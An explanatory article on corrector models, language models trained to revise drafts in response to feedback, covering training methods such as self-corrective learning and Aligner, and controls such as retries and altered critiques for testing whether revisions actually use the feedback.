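# Training models to revise outputs in response to feedback

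## What is a corrector model?

A corrector is a language model trained to take a draft, usually with a comment on it, and return a better version. The draft may be a program, a solution to a maths problem, an essay or a reply to a user. Researchers also call it a refiner, an editor or, when the drafts are programs, a repair model. Language models normally write an answer in a single pass. If the answer is almost right, the usual remedy is to start again, which discards the good parts along with the bad. In *Generating Sequences by Learning to [Self-]Correct*, Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022) proposed keeping the draft and training a second model to correct it.

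In one of their examples, Jennifer spends 20 minutes a day grooming each of her two dachshunds, and the model has to write a small program that calculates how many hours she spends on this in 30 days. Its draft prints 1200, which is the number of minutes. The right answer is 20 hours. Suppose a reader gives this critique: "Your total is in minutes. Divide it by 60 before you print it." Here are three programs that might come back.

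| Version | Program | Prints |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | `a = 20*2; b = a*30; answer = b` | 1200 |
| Copy of the draft | `a = 20*2; b = a*30; answer = b` | 1200 |
| Fresh solution | `groomings = 2*30; answer = groomings/3` | 20 |
| Targeted repair | `a = 20*2; b = a*30; c = b/60; answer = c` | 20 |

Trained correctors sometimes return a response unchanged. In *HelpSteer3*, a project at Nvidia, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a model to edit responses according to written feedback. After the first stage of training, it returned about 30% of responses unchanged, although the feedback named clear faults. They suspect that the model learned to copy because human editors keep most of a text, so a model trained to imitate them word by word gets most words right by copying.

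The new solution is based on the fact that three groomings fit into an hour. It is correct, but it doesn't visibly use the critique. It never divides minutes by 60, and it removes two lines that nobody had criticized. A grader who checks only the final number will still conclude that the feedback worked.

The targeted repair looks like faithful use of the critique, meaning that the revision makes the changes requested in a sound critique, keeps the rest, and would have been different had the critique been different. That last condition cannot be checked from the output alone. The corrector of Welleck and colleagues wrote the repair in the table using only the problem and the draft, without receiving a critique.

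Real revisions often fall between these cases. *Seq@K* (2026), a test of models under repeated feedback, includes a task in which the first attempt answered an off-topic question that it should have declined. The later attempts changed content that was not criticized in the feedback, so all five attempts had the same fault. With the same kind of feedback, Gemini 3 Flash added the refusal on its third attempt and passed on its fourth. Other revisions in that test made every change requested in the feedback but failed because they broke a requirement that the previous attempt had met.

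### Generator, critic and corrector

The generator is the model that writes the first draft, the critic is a model or person that identifies what is wrong with it, and the corrector is the model that writes the new version. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the early work, compares the three to a patient, a doctor and a treatment. It defines each by its inputs: the generator receives the problem, the critic receives the problem and the draft, and the corrector receives the problem, the draft and the feedback.

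*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma et al., 2026) distinguishes feedback that changes a single answer without changing the model from feedback used in training, which changes the model's weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) and so affects all later answers. Training a corrector combines the two, because developers change the weights once, hoping that feedback will then improve individual answers.

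Welleck and colleagues write the whole system as one formula:

p(y | x) = Σ p₀(y₀ | x) · p(y | y₀, x, f(y₀)), summed over all drafts y₀

The letter x stands for the problem, y₀ for a draft, y for the final output and f(y₀) for the feedback on the draft. The vertical bar means "given", so p₀(y₀ | x) is the probability that the generator writes the draft y₀, given the problem. The second factor is the probability that the corrector writes y, given the draft, the problem and the feedback. The formula multiplies these two probabilities for every draft the generator might write, and Σ means that the results are added up. In the grooming problem, one term of the sum is for the draft in minutes and its correction. Another is for a correct draft that the corrector leaves unchanged.

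There are too many possible drafts to compute this sum in practice, so the system samples one draft and then one revision of it. It can also feed the revision back in as a new draft and repeat. In recent set-ups, the corrector's input often also includes the earlier drafts and comments.

### What the feedback can be

The f in the formula is deliberately loose. For the grooming program it could be any of these:

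- nothing at all, or only a standing request to look again
- a score, such as 0 out of 1
- a test result: expected 20, got 1200
- a critique from a model: "The program never converts minutes to hours"
- a critique from a person: "I asked for hours and you gave me minutes"

In self-correction, a model revises its own draft with no outside information about whether or where it is wrong. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) calls this "intrinsic" self-correction to distinguish it from revision with help from people, tools or other models. The prompt may still contain an instruction. In the Google DeepMind paper *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues told the model that "there might be an error in the solution above", whether or not there was one.

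A score is easy to collect and use in training, but as Pan and colleagues point out, it often has too little detail to guide a repair. Execution feedback (compiler errors, test results or traces from running a program) is more specific. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) also lists proof assistants, search engines, known correct answers, people and stronger models as outside sources of feedback. Here, "outside critique" means a critique in ordinary language from a person or from a model other than the one that revises.

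What the critic has seen matters a good deal. When Welleck and colleagues added written feedback to their arithmetic experiments, the share of correct programs rose from 74.3% to 81.8%. But the critic, a version of GPT-3, could see the correct solution, so some of the gain may have come from comments that gave away answers. They used the result only to show that the idea was feasible. Many later experiments rely on a privileged teacher, a critic that sees the correct answer or hidden test results and is instructed not to reveal them.

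Even perfect feedback does not guarantee a good revision. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models writing tasks with requirements that a program can check, such as an exact word count or a set of compulsory words. After each draft, the program reported every remaining violation, and the model had up to eight revisions. Average success ranged from 17.4% for the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Weak first drafts do not explain this range. On the word-count tasks, Llama 3.1 8B finished between 42 and 77 percentage points ahead of three other small models when revising the same drafts, and it did better on their drafts than on its own. Larger models did not always do better, as Llama 3.1 8B also beat Qwen3 32B overall, 75.8% to 56.0%. One model, when asked for changes in length ranging from ten words fewer to twenty words more,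 typically left the word count unchanged. Vague or wrong feedback cannot explain the failures on these tasks, but counting words is a narrow task, and a model may handle a critique of an argument quite differently.

### One model or two

A corrector can be a separate model, which leaves the generator unchanged. This is convenient when the generator is very large or when its owner sells access but does not release the weights. Welleck and colleagues trained a corrector with 1.3 billion parameters on drafts from an equally small generator, then replaced that generator with GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. The corrector raised accuracy on arithmetic problems from 46.7% to 80.0%. However, it revised only the incorrect drafts in that experiment, and in practice someone would first have to identify them.

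The system of Wang and colleagues uses one model to draft, another to comment and a third to edit. Operators can run the models on different machines and choose how much computation to spend at each stage. Wang and colleagues estimate that a user waits only about twice as long as for a single answer, because comments are short and several can be generated in parallel. However, Kumar and colleagues note that a developer who uses separate correctors has to build and serve several models. They instead trained a single model to both draft and correct.

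When one model both answers and criticises, the prompt decides its role. In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026), for example, a model trained on critiques answers when given a question and criticises when given a question plus a solution. This requires storing and running only one set of weights, but training for one role also affects the other. A model trained to end with a correct answer may learn to write a better first draft and then hardly change it, as Kumar and colleagues observed. Its final accuracy rises, but it learns little about revising. A model that criticises its own drafts is also likely to miss the kinds of errors it tends to make.

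The terminology in this area can be misleading. Welleck and colleagues call their whole system a "self-corrector", although in most of their experiments one model writes the draft and a different one revises it.

### How training changes the model

In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model example inputs with the outputs they want, and adjust its weights to make those outputs more probable. For a corrector, the input is a problem, a draft and perhaps a critique, and the output is a good revision. This trains the model to imitate the example revisions, but doesn't score any revisions the model writes itself.

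In reinforcement learning, the model writes outputs and a reward scores them. The reward might come from a test suite, a comparison with the known answer, or another model trained to predict human judgements. Training then makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) singles out two differences from standard fine-tuning: the model trains on its own text instead of text from a fixed outside source, and bad outputs are also used to update the weights, making those outputs less likely.

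Chasing a reward can lead a model astray, for instance into repetitive or nonsensical text that happens to score well. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for drifting from a reference model, a saved copy from before this stage of training:

training reward = score − λ × KL(current model ‖ reference model)

KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far two probability distributions differ. Here it is the log-probability the current model gives a text minus the log-probability the reference model gives it, averaged over texts the current model writes. It is zero when the two models behave identically. The coefficient λ (lambda) sets how strongly training penalizes drift from the reference model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes this penalty as the most popular safeguard of its kind, present in most implementations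 as of 2026.

On-policy data are training examples built from the current model's own outputs. Lambert warns that some people use the term strictly, for text from the exact current weights, while others include text from a recent checkpoint of the same model. The distinction matters in practice for correctors because a fixed collection of drafts contains the mistakes of whichever model wrote them. When Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned a model on such a collection, it got steadily better at correcting the stored drafts but worse at correcting its own.

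Staying on-policy also seems to help a model keep what it already knows. Shenfeld and colleagues found that, at equal performance on a new task, models trained with reinforcement learning lost far less of their older skills than models trained with supervised fine-tuning. They attribute this to how far training moves the model from its starting point. In a toy experiment with handwritten digits, fine-tuning on labels chosen to minimise that distance caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The choice of training examples may therefore matter more than the algorithm.

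### Fixes, breaks and where an improvement comes from

The fix rate and the break rate describe what a corrector does to a batch of answers. The fix rate is the share of wrong first answers that the corrector fixes, and the break rate is the share of right first answers that it makes wrong.

Papers do not always report fix and break rates directly. Kumar and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, on competition maths before any training in correction. Its first answers were right 52.6% of the time, but when it was asked to revise them, accuracy fell to 41.4%. Of all problems, 4.6% went from wrong to right and 15.8% from right to wrong. The fix rate was therefore about 10% of the answers that were wrong at first (4.6/47.4), and the break rate was about 30% of those that were right (15.8/52.6).

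Models can now do much better, at least with detailed feedback. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a filter flagged solutions with a suspected defect, and the model retried only those. When feedback described what had gone wrong and how badly, the model fixed 48.7% of the 372 flagged wrong answers and broke 3.6% of the 505 flagged right ones. When feedback only marked the faulty step, the rates were 39.2% and 5.3%. Whether revision improves overall accuracy depends on the fix rate, the break rate and how many first answers were right.

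The comparison between the two kinds of feedback suggests that the content of feedback has some effect, but a fix rate alone cannot show this. The corrector's factor in the formula conditions on the draft, the problem and the feedback, and a better y can come from any of them. The critique may have pointed to the error, the draft may have been a sound start with an error obvious enough to find without help, or the model may have been luckier on another attempt at the problem. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki et al., 2026) lists resampling, corrected formatting and extra computation among the reasons why later attempts succeed. Careful experiments therefore include a retry control, which is a run with the same number of attempts and no critique.

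The open question is therefore which of these abilities training strengthens. A model that gets better at trying again will score higher on every benchmark whose problems contain all the information needed, but it will help much less when a user's comment adds new information. For example, if Jennifer replies that she now has three dogs, the answer becomes 30 hours, and repeated attempts at the original problem won't reliably produce that answer.

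## How can one tell whether a revision used the critique?

Most critiques in benchmarks point out a mistake that the model could in principle have found by itself, unlike the news of a third dog, so a correct revision doesn't show whether the critique contributed. To find out, researchers rerun the same corrector on the same draft with the critique removed, replaced or altered. For the grooming program, the runs might look like this.

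| Run | Message that comes with the draft | What it tests for |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | "Revise your solution." | Luck on another attempt, extra computation |
| Bare verdict | "Your answer is wrong." | The hint that something needs changing |
| Own critique | Whatever the corrector writes about its own draft | The effect of a written analysis without outside information |
| Unrelated critique | "Your loop skips the last name in the list." | The effect of any critical-sounding text |
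| Answer alone | "The answer is 20." | A leaked answer |
| Changed critique | "I have three dogs now, and I want hours." | Whether the revision follows the content: it should now print 30 |

### Retrying without a critique

Early experiments comparing critique with simple retries gave discouraging results. *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (2023) tested GPT-4 on graph colouring, where connected points must get different colours. GPT-4 improved over several rounds when a reliable program checked its answers, but the content of the criticism made no difference. Sampling many answers and letting the program pick a correct one worked equally well. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) extended the tests to planning and a number puzzle, and more detailed feedback lowered performance in two of its three domains.

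Newer models sometimes show the same pattern. In the puzzles of *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mini did best, solving 18%, when they simply continued from saved progress after a repeated prompt. But GPT-5 Thinking did best with feedback that suggested moves, solving 68%.

A retry can start from the draft or from scratch, and the choice can decide the outcome. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) compared both on programming tasks that small models (0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters) had failed eight times. Over 290 combinations of task and model, starting from scratch solved 18 more than retrying with the failed program shown. Adding real test results to the failed program solved 15 more than adding filler of the same shape, so the content of the feedback seemed to matter, although this advantage reversed in a small separate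 sample. But starting from scratch and retrying with the failed program plus real test results each solved 26, so the feedback had mainly offset the harm of showing the model its own bad code. An experiment with only one of the two controls, filler or starting from scratch, would have been misleading.

Many experiments also stop as soon as a checker accepts an answer. Accuracy then cannot fall, because the model never revises a correct answer. In these experiments, a request to revise implies that the last answer was wrong, so even a retry with no critique contains a hint.

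### Hints and leaked answers

Telling a model only that its output is wrong reveals the correct answer to a yes-or-no question, but reveals very little about how to correct a long program. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) compared feedback on the specific error with a message saying only that the answer was incorrect and the model should try again. The task was to translate English requirements into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about timing. Across four models, accuracy was 9.6 to 26.5 percentage points higher with specific feedback.

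A verdict can also change answers without improving them. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), a model was told that its answer was wrong whether or not it was. It abandoned 22–32% of its right answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. An experiment that revises only wrong drafts would count the corrections but miss the abandoned right answers.

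A critic that has seen the answer may leak it. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tests for this by comparing three variants: a critique without the answer, the answer without a critique, and a generic message that the solution contains errors. In the first variant, the critic also deletes any comment that contains the reference answer, unless the student's solution already contains it. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning with a privileged teacher, checks for leaks afterwards and flagged the teacher as revealing the solution in 0.3% of cases. Such checks look for explicit answers, so they can miss a critique that gives most of the solution without stating the result.

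### Replacing or changing the critique

When a corrector criticises its own draft, it gets an extra round of analysis but no outside information. If its own critique helps as much as an outside one, the outside critic has added nothing. An unrelated critique tests whether any criticism, regardless of content, makes a model more careful. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) uses a particularly strict version of this test. The model writes inputs meant to expose faults in programs, and the real feedback lists which faults its earlier inputs detected. The placebo has the same format and length but pairs inputs and faults at random.

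The same idea works on training data. Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, trained models to revise answers using a critique and found that the gains depended on how relevant and specific the critiques were. But their models receive no critique at test time, so the result concerns what makes good training material and doesn't show that the trained models can use a new critique.

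The most direct way to test whether a revision used the critique is to change the critique and see whether the revision changes accordingly. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang and colleagues kept a draft fixed and varied only the number of words to add or remove. A model that used the feedback faithfully would change the length by the requested amount each time. Gemma 2 9B came fairly close in both directions, while Qwen3 32B could cut too much when asked to shorten and add too little when asked to lengthen. Each model's pattern on 24 texts closely resembled its pattern on 48 others. The effect of training differed between models. The untrained base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B both hardly responded to many requests for cuts. Instruction tuning, the general training that turns a base model into an assistant, largely fixed this in Llama. In Qwen, it reduced the number of edits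 that moved the length further from the target, but it also made the model more likely to leave the length unchanged.

*RefineBench* (2025) scores answers against a checklist. In one experiment, models received only half the checklist items as feedback, so the other half served as a control. The models generally fixed the points in the feedback and struggled with the rest. Having another attempt cannot by itself explain this difference, because both halves were scored on the same attempt. With access to the whole checklist, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 29.5% to 75.8% over five turns, compared with only 31.3% without it. This is a best case, because the feedback came from the same checklist used for scoring.

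The reverse test keeps the point of the critique and changes its form. *Feedback as an Interface* (2026) does this for translation, holding the score, main issue and recommendation fixed while varying the wording and amount of supporting detail. If the revision changes a lot, the model is responding to something other than the critique's point.

### Thirteen models as students and teachers

In June 2026, Cupiał and colleagues tested the retry control, the model's own critique and outside critiques in one experiment. Each of thirteen open-weight models, with 1 to 120 billion parameters, acted as both a student, which solves problems, and a teacher, which comments on wrong answers, giving 169 student-teacher pairs. A student had up to ten attempts and stopped once a checker accepted its answer. In the retry runs, the student could see its earlier attempt and received only an instruction to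 correct it.

The four task sets were olympiad maths (Omni-MATH), competitive programming (Codeforces), puzzles about unfamiliar languages (Linguini) and coloured-grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-1). The table shows the average rise in accuracy from the first attempt to the tenth, in percentage points.

| Task set | Retry | Own critique | Best teacher | Retry as a share of best-teacher gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
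| Omni-MATH | 20.7 | 24.7 | 36.9 | 56% |
| Codeforces | 17.8 | 23.8 | 35.1 | 51% |
| Linguini | 7.6 | 9.1 | 17.6 | 43% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 11.6 | 17.1 | 23.1 | 50% |

So about half of what looks like learning from a good teacher also happens without one. The other half is still substantial.

The gain from self-criticism is smaller and less consistent. On Omni-MATH, six of the thirteen students gained less from their own critiques than from plain retrying. GPT-OSS 120B, for example, gained 6.6 points from its own critiques and 14.3 from retrying, whereas Qwen3.5 9B gained more from its own critiques (53.1 points) than from retrying (24.6). On Codeforces and ARC-AGI-1, a model in the teacher's role also saw test results or a report on the faulty grid. Its critique of its own work could therefore include outside information, which may be why self-criticism added most on those two sets.

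The best-teacher column somewhat overstates the gain from feedback, because Cupiał and colleagues picked the best teacher for each student after seeing the results. With 512 Omni-MATH problems, chance alone could raise the top score among thirteen equally good teachers by perhaps three or four points, much less than the 16-point advantage over retrying. The best teacher for Qwen3.5 27B on Omni-MATH was Qwen3.5 27B itself. The ARC-AGI-1 row needs more caution, because Gemma 4 31B got about 10% of first answers right in its retry run and about 53% in its feedback runs, before any feedback had arrived. Something else must have differed between those runs.

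A good teacher may also do the student's work. Llama 3.2 1B solved 1.8% of the Codeforces problems by retrying and 21.3% with GPT-OSS 120B as its teacher. The main experiment gave teachers no reference solutions, but a teacher that can solve a problem can pass on the method. In one published dialogue about a grid puzzle, GPT-OSS 120B did the hard part by explaining which rotation to apply to each of four copies of a shape, and Gemma 4 31B then used the critique to draw the grid correctly. An audit with a single student model found leaks in at most 5% of the teachers' comments on Omni-MATH and Linguini, but it did not cover Codeforces.

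Cupiał and colleagues also asked whether the student or the teacher matters more. Across the pairs, the student's identity explained 77.1–96.5% of the variation in gains, depending on the task set, and the teacher's identity explained 1.3–12.4%. (A table in their appendix gives slightly different ranges, 79.9–96.3% and 1.2–13.2%.) They conclude that the main bottleneck is the student's ability to act on feedback. This slightly overstates the result, because the gains include whatever a student would have gained just by retrying, so some of the student's share reflects skill at retrying. The teacher could still matter a lot to a particular student. On Omni-MATH, the gap between a student's best and worst teacher averaged 15.8 points in final accuracy.

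A model that does better on first attempts can improve less when it revises. On Codeforces, averaged over teachers, GPT-OSS 120B started at 68.3% and gained 12.9 points, while Gemma 4 31B started at 57.5% and gained 33.6 points, finishing at 91.1%.

Cupiał and colleagues tested all thirteen models as released, without special training to use feedback, and they leave open whether their conclusions hold for models with such training. Their results are best read as a baseline that a model trained to use feedback should beat.

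### User feedback, shown and withheld

In benchmarks, the feedback usually comes from another model. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, instead studied the kind of comments users write. In September 2026, they compared revisions of the same response made with and without the feedback, using a large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3 8B.

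In the first part, Gemini 3 Flash itself planted a known error in each of 2,000 responses. For example, it turned a command that deletes inactive users into one that deletes all users. It also wrote short, casual comments in the style of a user, at three levels of detail. Revisions fixed the planted error at these rates:

| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
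| Only that the response is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The bare verdict accounts for roughly a third of the full benefit in both models, and the rest depends on the critique's content. The larger model gained less, mainly because it found most of the errors without help. The two middle rows come from a smaller sample. For Qwen3 8B, the paper's text gives 42.7% and 77.9% for the first and last rows, but its tables give the figures above.

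The second part used 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations. The share of revisions that addressed the user's complaint rose from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one. These figures are less certain, because the model that judged the revisions agreed only weakly with human annotators. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors. The study also filtered out feedback that expressed one user's preferences, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan. A model retrying without the feedback couldn't infer such preferences, so the filter removed cases in which feedback should help most.

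Don-Yehiya and colleagues then asked a judge model which of the two revisions was better overall, and looked at cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem. For the large model's revisions, the judge chose the fixed version in 54.6% of the planted-error cases and 34% of the real ones. The judge seems to have favoured general polish over the specific correction. Scoring revisions only by overall preference can therefore miss faithful use of a critique, even with a proper control.

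### When the feedback is nearly perfect

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked how far good feedback can take a model. (This is not the Jiang who led the word-count study.) They tested Llama 3.3, two Llama 4 models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, all now old, on nine sets of questions. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini wrote feedback using the correct answer and, if there was one, a full worked solution. A filter replaced the final answer in the feedback with "[masked]". For long multiplications, it also hid the intermediate products, because showing them would have reduced the task to addition. Each model had up to ten rounds.

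For each task, they estimated the accuracy an ideal model would reach if it acted on all the feedback it received. Every model levelled off below this target. The best models finished 15–25% short on problems from AIME, a US maths competition, and 3–8% short on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Depending on the task and version, a classifier attributed 62.8–100% of Claude 3.7's remaining errors to the model's failure to act on sound feedback.

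The content of the feedback did help. With GPT-4.1 mini's feedback, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME, 26.7 points more than with the verdict alone, though this is a difference of only eight problems because AIME has 30 a year. On GPQA it reached 96.5%, against 85.9% with the verdict alone. GPQA questions have four options, so a program trying each letter in turn would score 100% within four attempts. The model was failing to use even the information that its last choice was wrong. Jiang and colleagues found that models often stuck to one or two options, and that forcing them to discard answers they had already tried raised accuracy, though still not to the target.

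"Near-perfect" overstates the quality of some of this feedback. In one of the paper's examples of resistance, Llama 4 Scout was asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution and chose wheat. The feedback advised it to identify the crop that came first but gave no facts about that crop, so Scout had little to act on beyond the verdict, and it chose wheat again. The case for resistance is stronger on maths problems, where a critique can point to a faulty step without revealing the result.

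High confidence, familiar subject matter and long chains of reasoning did not explain the failures. Jiang and colleagues suggest supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning as the most promising remedy, but they tested neither because training such large models is expensive.

### Applying the controls to training

To judge a trained corrector, one needs to know how much a critique adds to a retry, both before and after training:

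benefit of the critique = accuracy with the critique − accuracy with a retry

Suppose training raises a model's accuracy with a critique from 50% to 70%. If its accuracy when retrying without a critique also rises, from 40% to 60%, the critique adds 10 points both before and after training, and the model has only become better at retrying. If its accuracy without a critique stays at 40%, the critique's benefit grows from 10 points to 30, and the model has become better at using critiques. Another control is to train a second edit model that never sees feedback.

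For any method of training a corrector, it is worth asking:

- Does the critique beat the same number of attempts without one, including attempts from scratch?
- Does it beat a bare message that the draft is wrong?
- What had the critic seen, and could the critique have given away the answer or the method?
- Does the revision change when the critique changes, and does an unrelated critique fail to help?
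- Did the test include right drafts, so that it measured breaks as well as fixes?
- Did training increase the benefit of the critique, or only the accuracy?

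## How is a corrector trained on pairs of worse and better outputs?

Training a corrector requires bad outputs paired with better ones, and few such datasets exist. But a model that attempts the same problem many times will usually produce both. In 2022, Welleck and colleagues used this in a training method called self-corrective learning. It needs a value function, v(y), that scores each output y. For maths programs, v was 1 if the program printed the right answer and 0 otherwise. For sentences that had to include certain words, v was the share of those words present.

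### Self-corrective learning, step by step

1. The generator writes several outputs for each problem. These form the pool.
2. The value function scores every output in the pool.
3. The algorithm pairs each output with every higher-scoring output for the same problem.
4. It picks pairs for training, preferring large improvements and small edits.
5. The corrector reads the problem and the worse output, and training makes the better output more probable.
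6. The updated corrector revises outputs from the pool, and its revisions join the pool with their own scores.
7. The process repeats from step 3.

The preference in step 4 comes from this formula:

P(y → y′) ∝ exp(α · [v(y′) − v(y)] + β · s(y, y′))

Here y is the worse output, y′ is a better one, and s(y, y′) measures how similar they are. The settings α (alpha) and β (beta) determine how much improvement and similarity count. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so each candidate's probability is its value divided by the total for all the candidates that could correct y.

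Suppose a sentence has to contain "dog", "park", "ball" and "catch", and the draft is "A dog runs in the park." It has two of the four words, so it scores 0.5. The pool holds three better sentences. With invented similarities, and with α and β both set to 4, the selection works out like this:

| Candidate | Improvement | Similarity | Exponent | exp | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog runs in the park with a ball. | 0.25 | 0.9 | 4.6 | 99.5 | 33% |
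| A dog runs in the park to catch a ball. | 0.50 | 0.8 | 5.2 | 181.3 | 59% |
| Children throw a ball for their dog to catch at the park. | 0.50 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 24.5 | 8% |

The exponent for the sentence about a dog running to catch a ball is 4 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.8 = 5.2. If β were 0, similarity would have no effect, and the chances would be 16%, 42% and 42%.

When programs score either 0 or 1, every pair goes from a wrong program to a right one. The improvement is always 1, so α has no effect and similarity alone determines which pairs the formula favours. In the grooming problem, it would favour the repair that adds a division by 60 over the fresh solution. This encourages the corrector to keep the sound parts of a draft, even though no critique is involved.

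Step 6 brings the training data closer to on-policy, because it adds the corrector's own mistakes to the generator's.

### What the corrector gained

For the maths experiments, Welleck and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo to write programs, and trained a copy of it further to act as the corrector. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, 8.57% of the drafts were right, and one revision raised this to 21.26%. On Multitask, which combines four easier arithmetic sets, accuracy rose from 49.02% to 73.53%. A version of GPT-Neo twice as large, fine-tuned by another group, scored 18.80% on GSM8K without a corrector, and 19.50% when its training also included programs it had sampled itself. So extra sampled programs alone did not bring a comparable gain, at least for that model.

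These numbers are history, but the ablations (runs with one part of the method removed) are still informative:

| Version | Multitask, % right | Required words present, % |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 49.02 | 91.38 |
| Full method | 78.24 | 94.55 |
| Pairs drawn uniformly, without the formula | 77.25 | 93.49 |
| No rule that the target must be better | 62.35 | 91.76 |

The formula added only about a point on each task. The requirement that the target score higher than the draft mattered much more. Without it, the sentences hardly improved, yet maths accuracy still rose by 13 points, almost half of the full gain. The maths figures match the runs that revised only wrong drafts, where accuracy can't fall, so even a corrector not trained specifically to improve drafts can gain from another attempt. Welleck and colleagues did not run a retry control, and this ablation is the closest substitute.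 Step 6 helped more than the formula did. Removing it lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 23.96% to 17.60%.

A corrector trained on GPT-Neo's drafts also improved GPT-3's accuracy on GSM8K, from 6.96% to 24.30% for the original model and from 36.80% to 45.00% for an instruction-tuned version. Training the corrector on the instruction-tuned model's own drafts raised that model's accuracy only slightly more, to 45.92%. Again the corrector revised only wrong drafts. It fixed about 17% of GPT-Neo's wrong drafts, 19% of GPT-3's and 13% of the instruction-tuned model's. The corrector may work across models because they make similar mistakes, or because it often solves the problem afresh and makes little use of the draft. A run with drafts from unrelated problems could have distinguished between these explanations.

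A value function can also reward changes that readers would not call corrections. In a third task, the generator continued a piece of text, and Perspective, an automatic service, scored how toxic the result was. After up to three revisions, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation among 25 fell from 52.0% to 2.6%, lower than two reinforcement learning methods had achieved. In one published example, the draft has a politician calling the Trump administration "a bunch of idiots", and the revision has the same politician dismissing the administration's support for a trade agreement. The revision is more polite, but it reports a different statement. Perspective provided both the training signal and the test score, so neither measured whether the meaning had changed.

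### Adding written feedback to the pairs

The same algorithm can store feedback with every output and give it to the corrector. Welleck and colleagues obtained the rise from 74.31% to 81.76% on Multitask this way, with up to five revisions and a critic that had access to the correct solution. The critic's remarks, such as "In the initial guess, 3 should be subtracted", can nearly reveal the answer.

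When a program was already right, the critic wrote only "Correct", which gave the corrector a hint to leave it unchanged. In the runs that revised only wrong drafts, this hint was unnecessary, and feedback raised accuracy from 79.80% to 82.35%. So roughly two thirds of the 7.5-point gain seems to come from the verdict, which leaves about 2.5 points for the critique's content, including anything it leaked. Welleck and colleagues also trained the corrector to predict the words of the feedback as well as the revision, which may have helped it for reasons unrelated to reading critiques.

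In the other two tasks, the training feedback came from the target output. For the sentences, a program compared the draft with the target and listed the required words that only the target contained. For toxicity, the feedback was the attribute, such as profanity, that decreased most from draft to target. There is no target at test time, so the feedback was a list of every missing word or the draft's worst attribute. The gains were small: the share of required words present rose from 94.58% to 95.88%, and the share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 2.6% to 2.0%. In training, the feedback always described a change made in the target, which a critic who has seen only the draft can't guarantee. The corrector could also find the missing words itself by comparing the draft with the assignment.

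### Aligner

In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) built pairs from ordinary assistant replies, which no program can check. They collected about 27,000 questions and had several open models answer them. GPT-4, paid annotators and Llama 2 70B then rewrote the answers to be more helpful, harmless and honest, leaving unchanged those that already met these principles. This gave 50,000 triples of question, original answer and corrected answer.

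Training is plain supervised fine-tuning. The corrector receives the question, the original answer, and a standing instruction to make the answer more helpful and harmless, and it learns to produce the corrected answer. Its input does not include a critique, although the instructions to GPT-4 for writing the corrections mention a critique of each answer. Before this stage, the corrector goes through a warm-up in which it learns to copy answers unchanged, so it starts out keeping the text and then learns to change it. Ji and colleagues report that the warm-up improved the final result.

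They trained correctors with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters and put each behind eleven models, GPT-4 and Claude 2 among them. The abstract states that the 7-billion version improved helpfulness by 68.9% and harmlessness by 23.8% on average. These percentages are net win rates:

net win rate = (wins − losses) / all comparisons

If a judge prefers the corrected answer in 50 cases out of 100, prefers the original in 27 and calls the rest ties, the net win rate is 23%. The body of the paper gives the helpfulness gain as 21.9%. Both figures can be derived from the same results, with 23% as the average for two dialogue sets, one of which measures empathy, and 21.9% as the average for two sets of risky questions.

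Longer answers may explain part of the gain. Among the eleven models, Claude 2 gained most in helpfulness on the risky questions, and correction more than tripled the length of its answers. But Llama 2 70B's answers became about a quarter shorter, and human judges largely agreed with GPT-4's verdicts in a check on four models. A trained corrector was not always necessary. When GPT-4 criticised and revised its own answers, its net gain in helpfulness was 26.6%, compared with 17.5% from the 7-billion-parameter corrector, although the corrector did better on harmlessness (26.9% against 15.3%).

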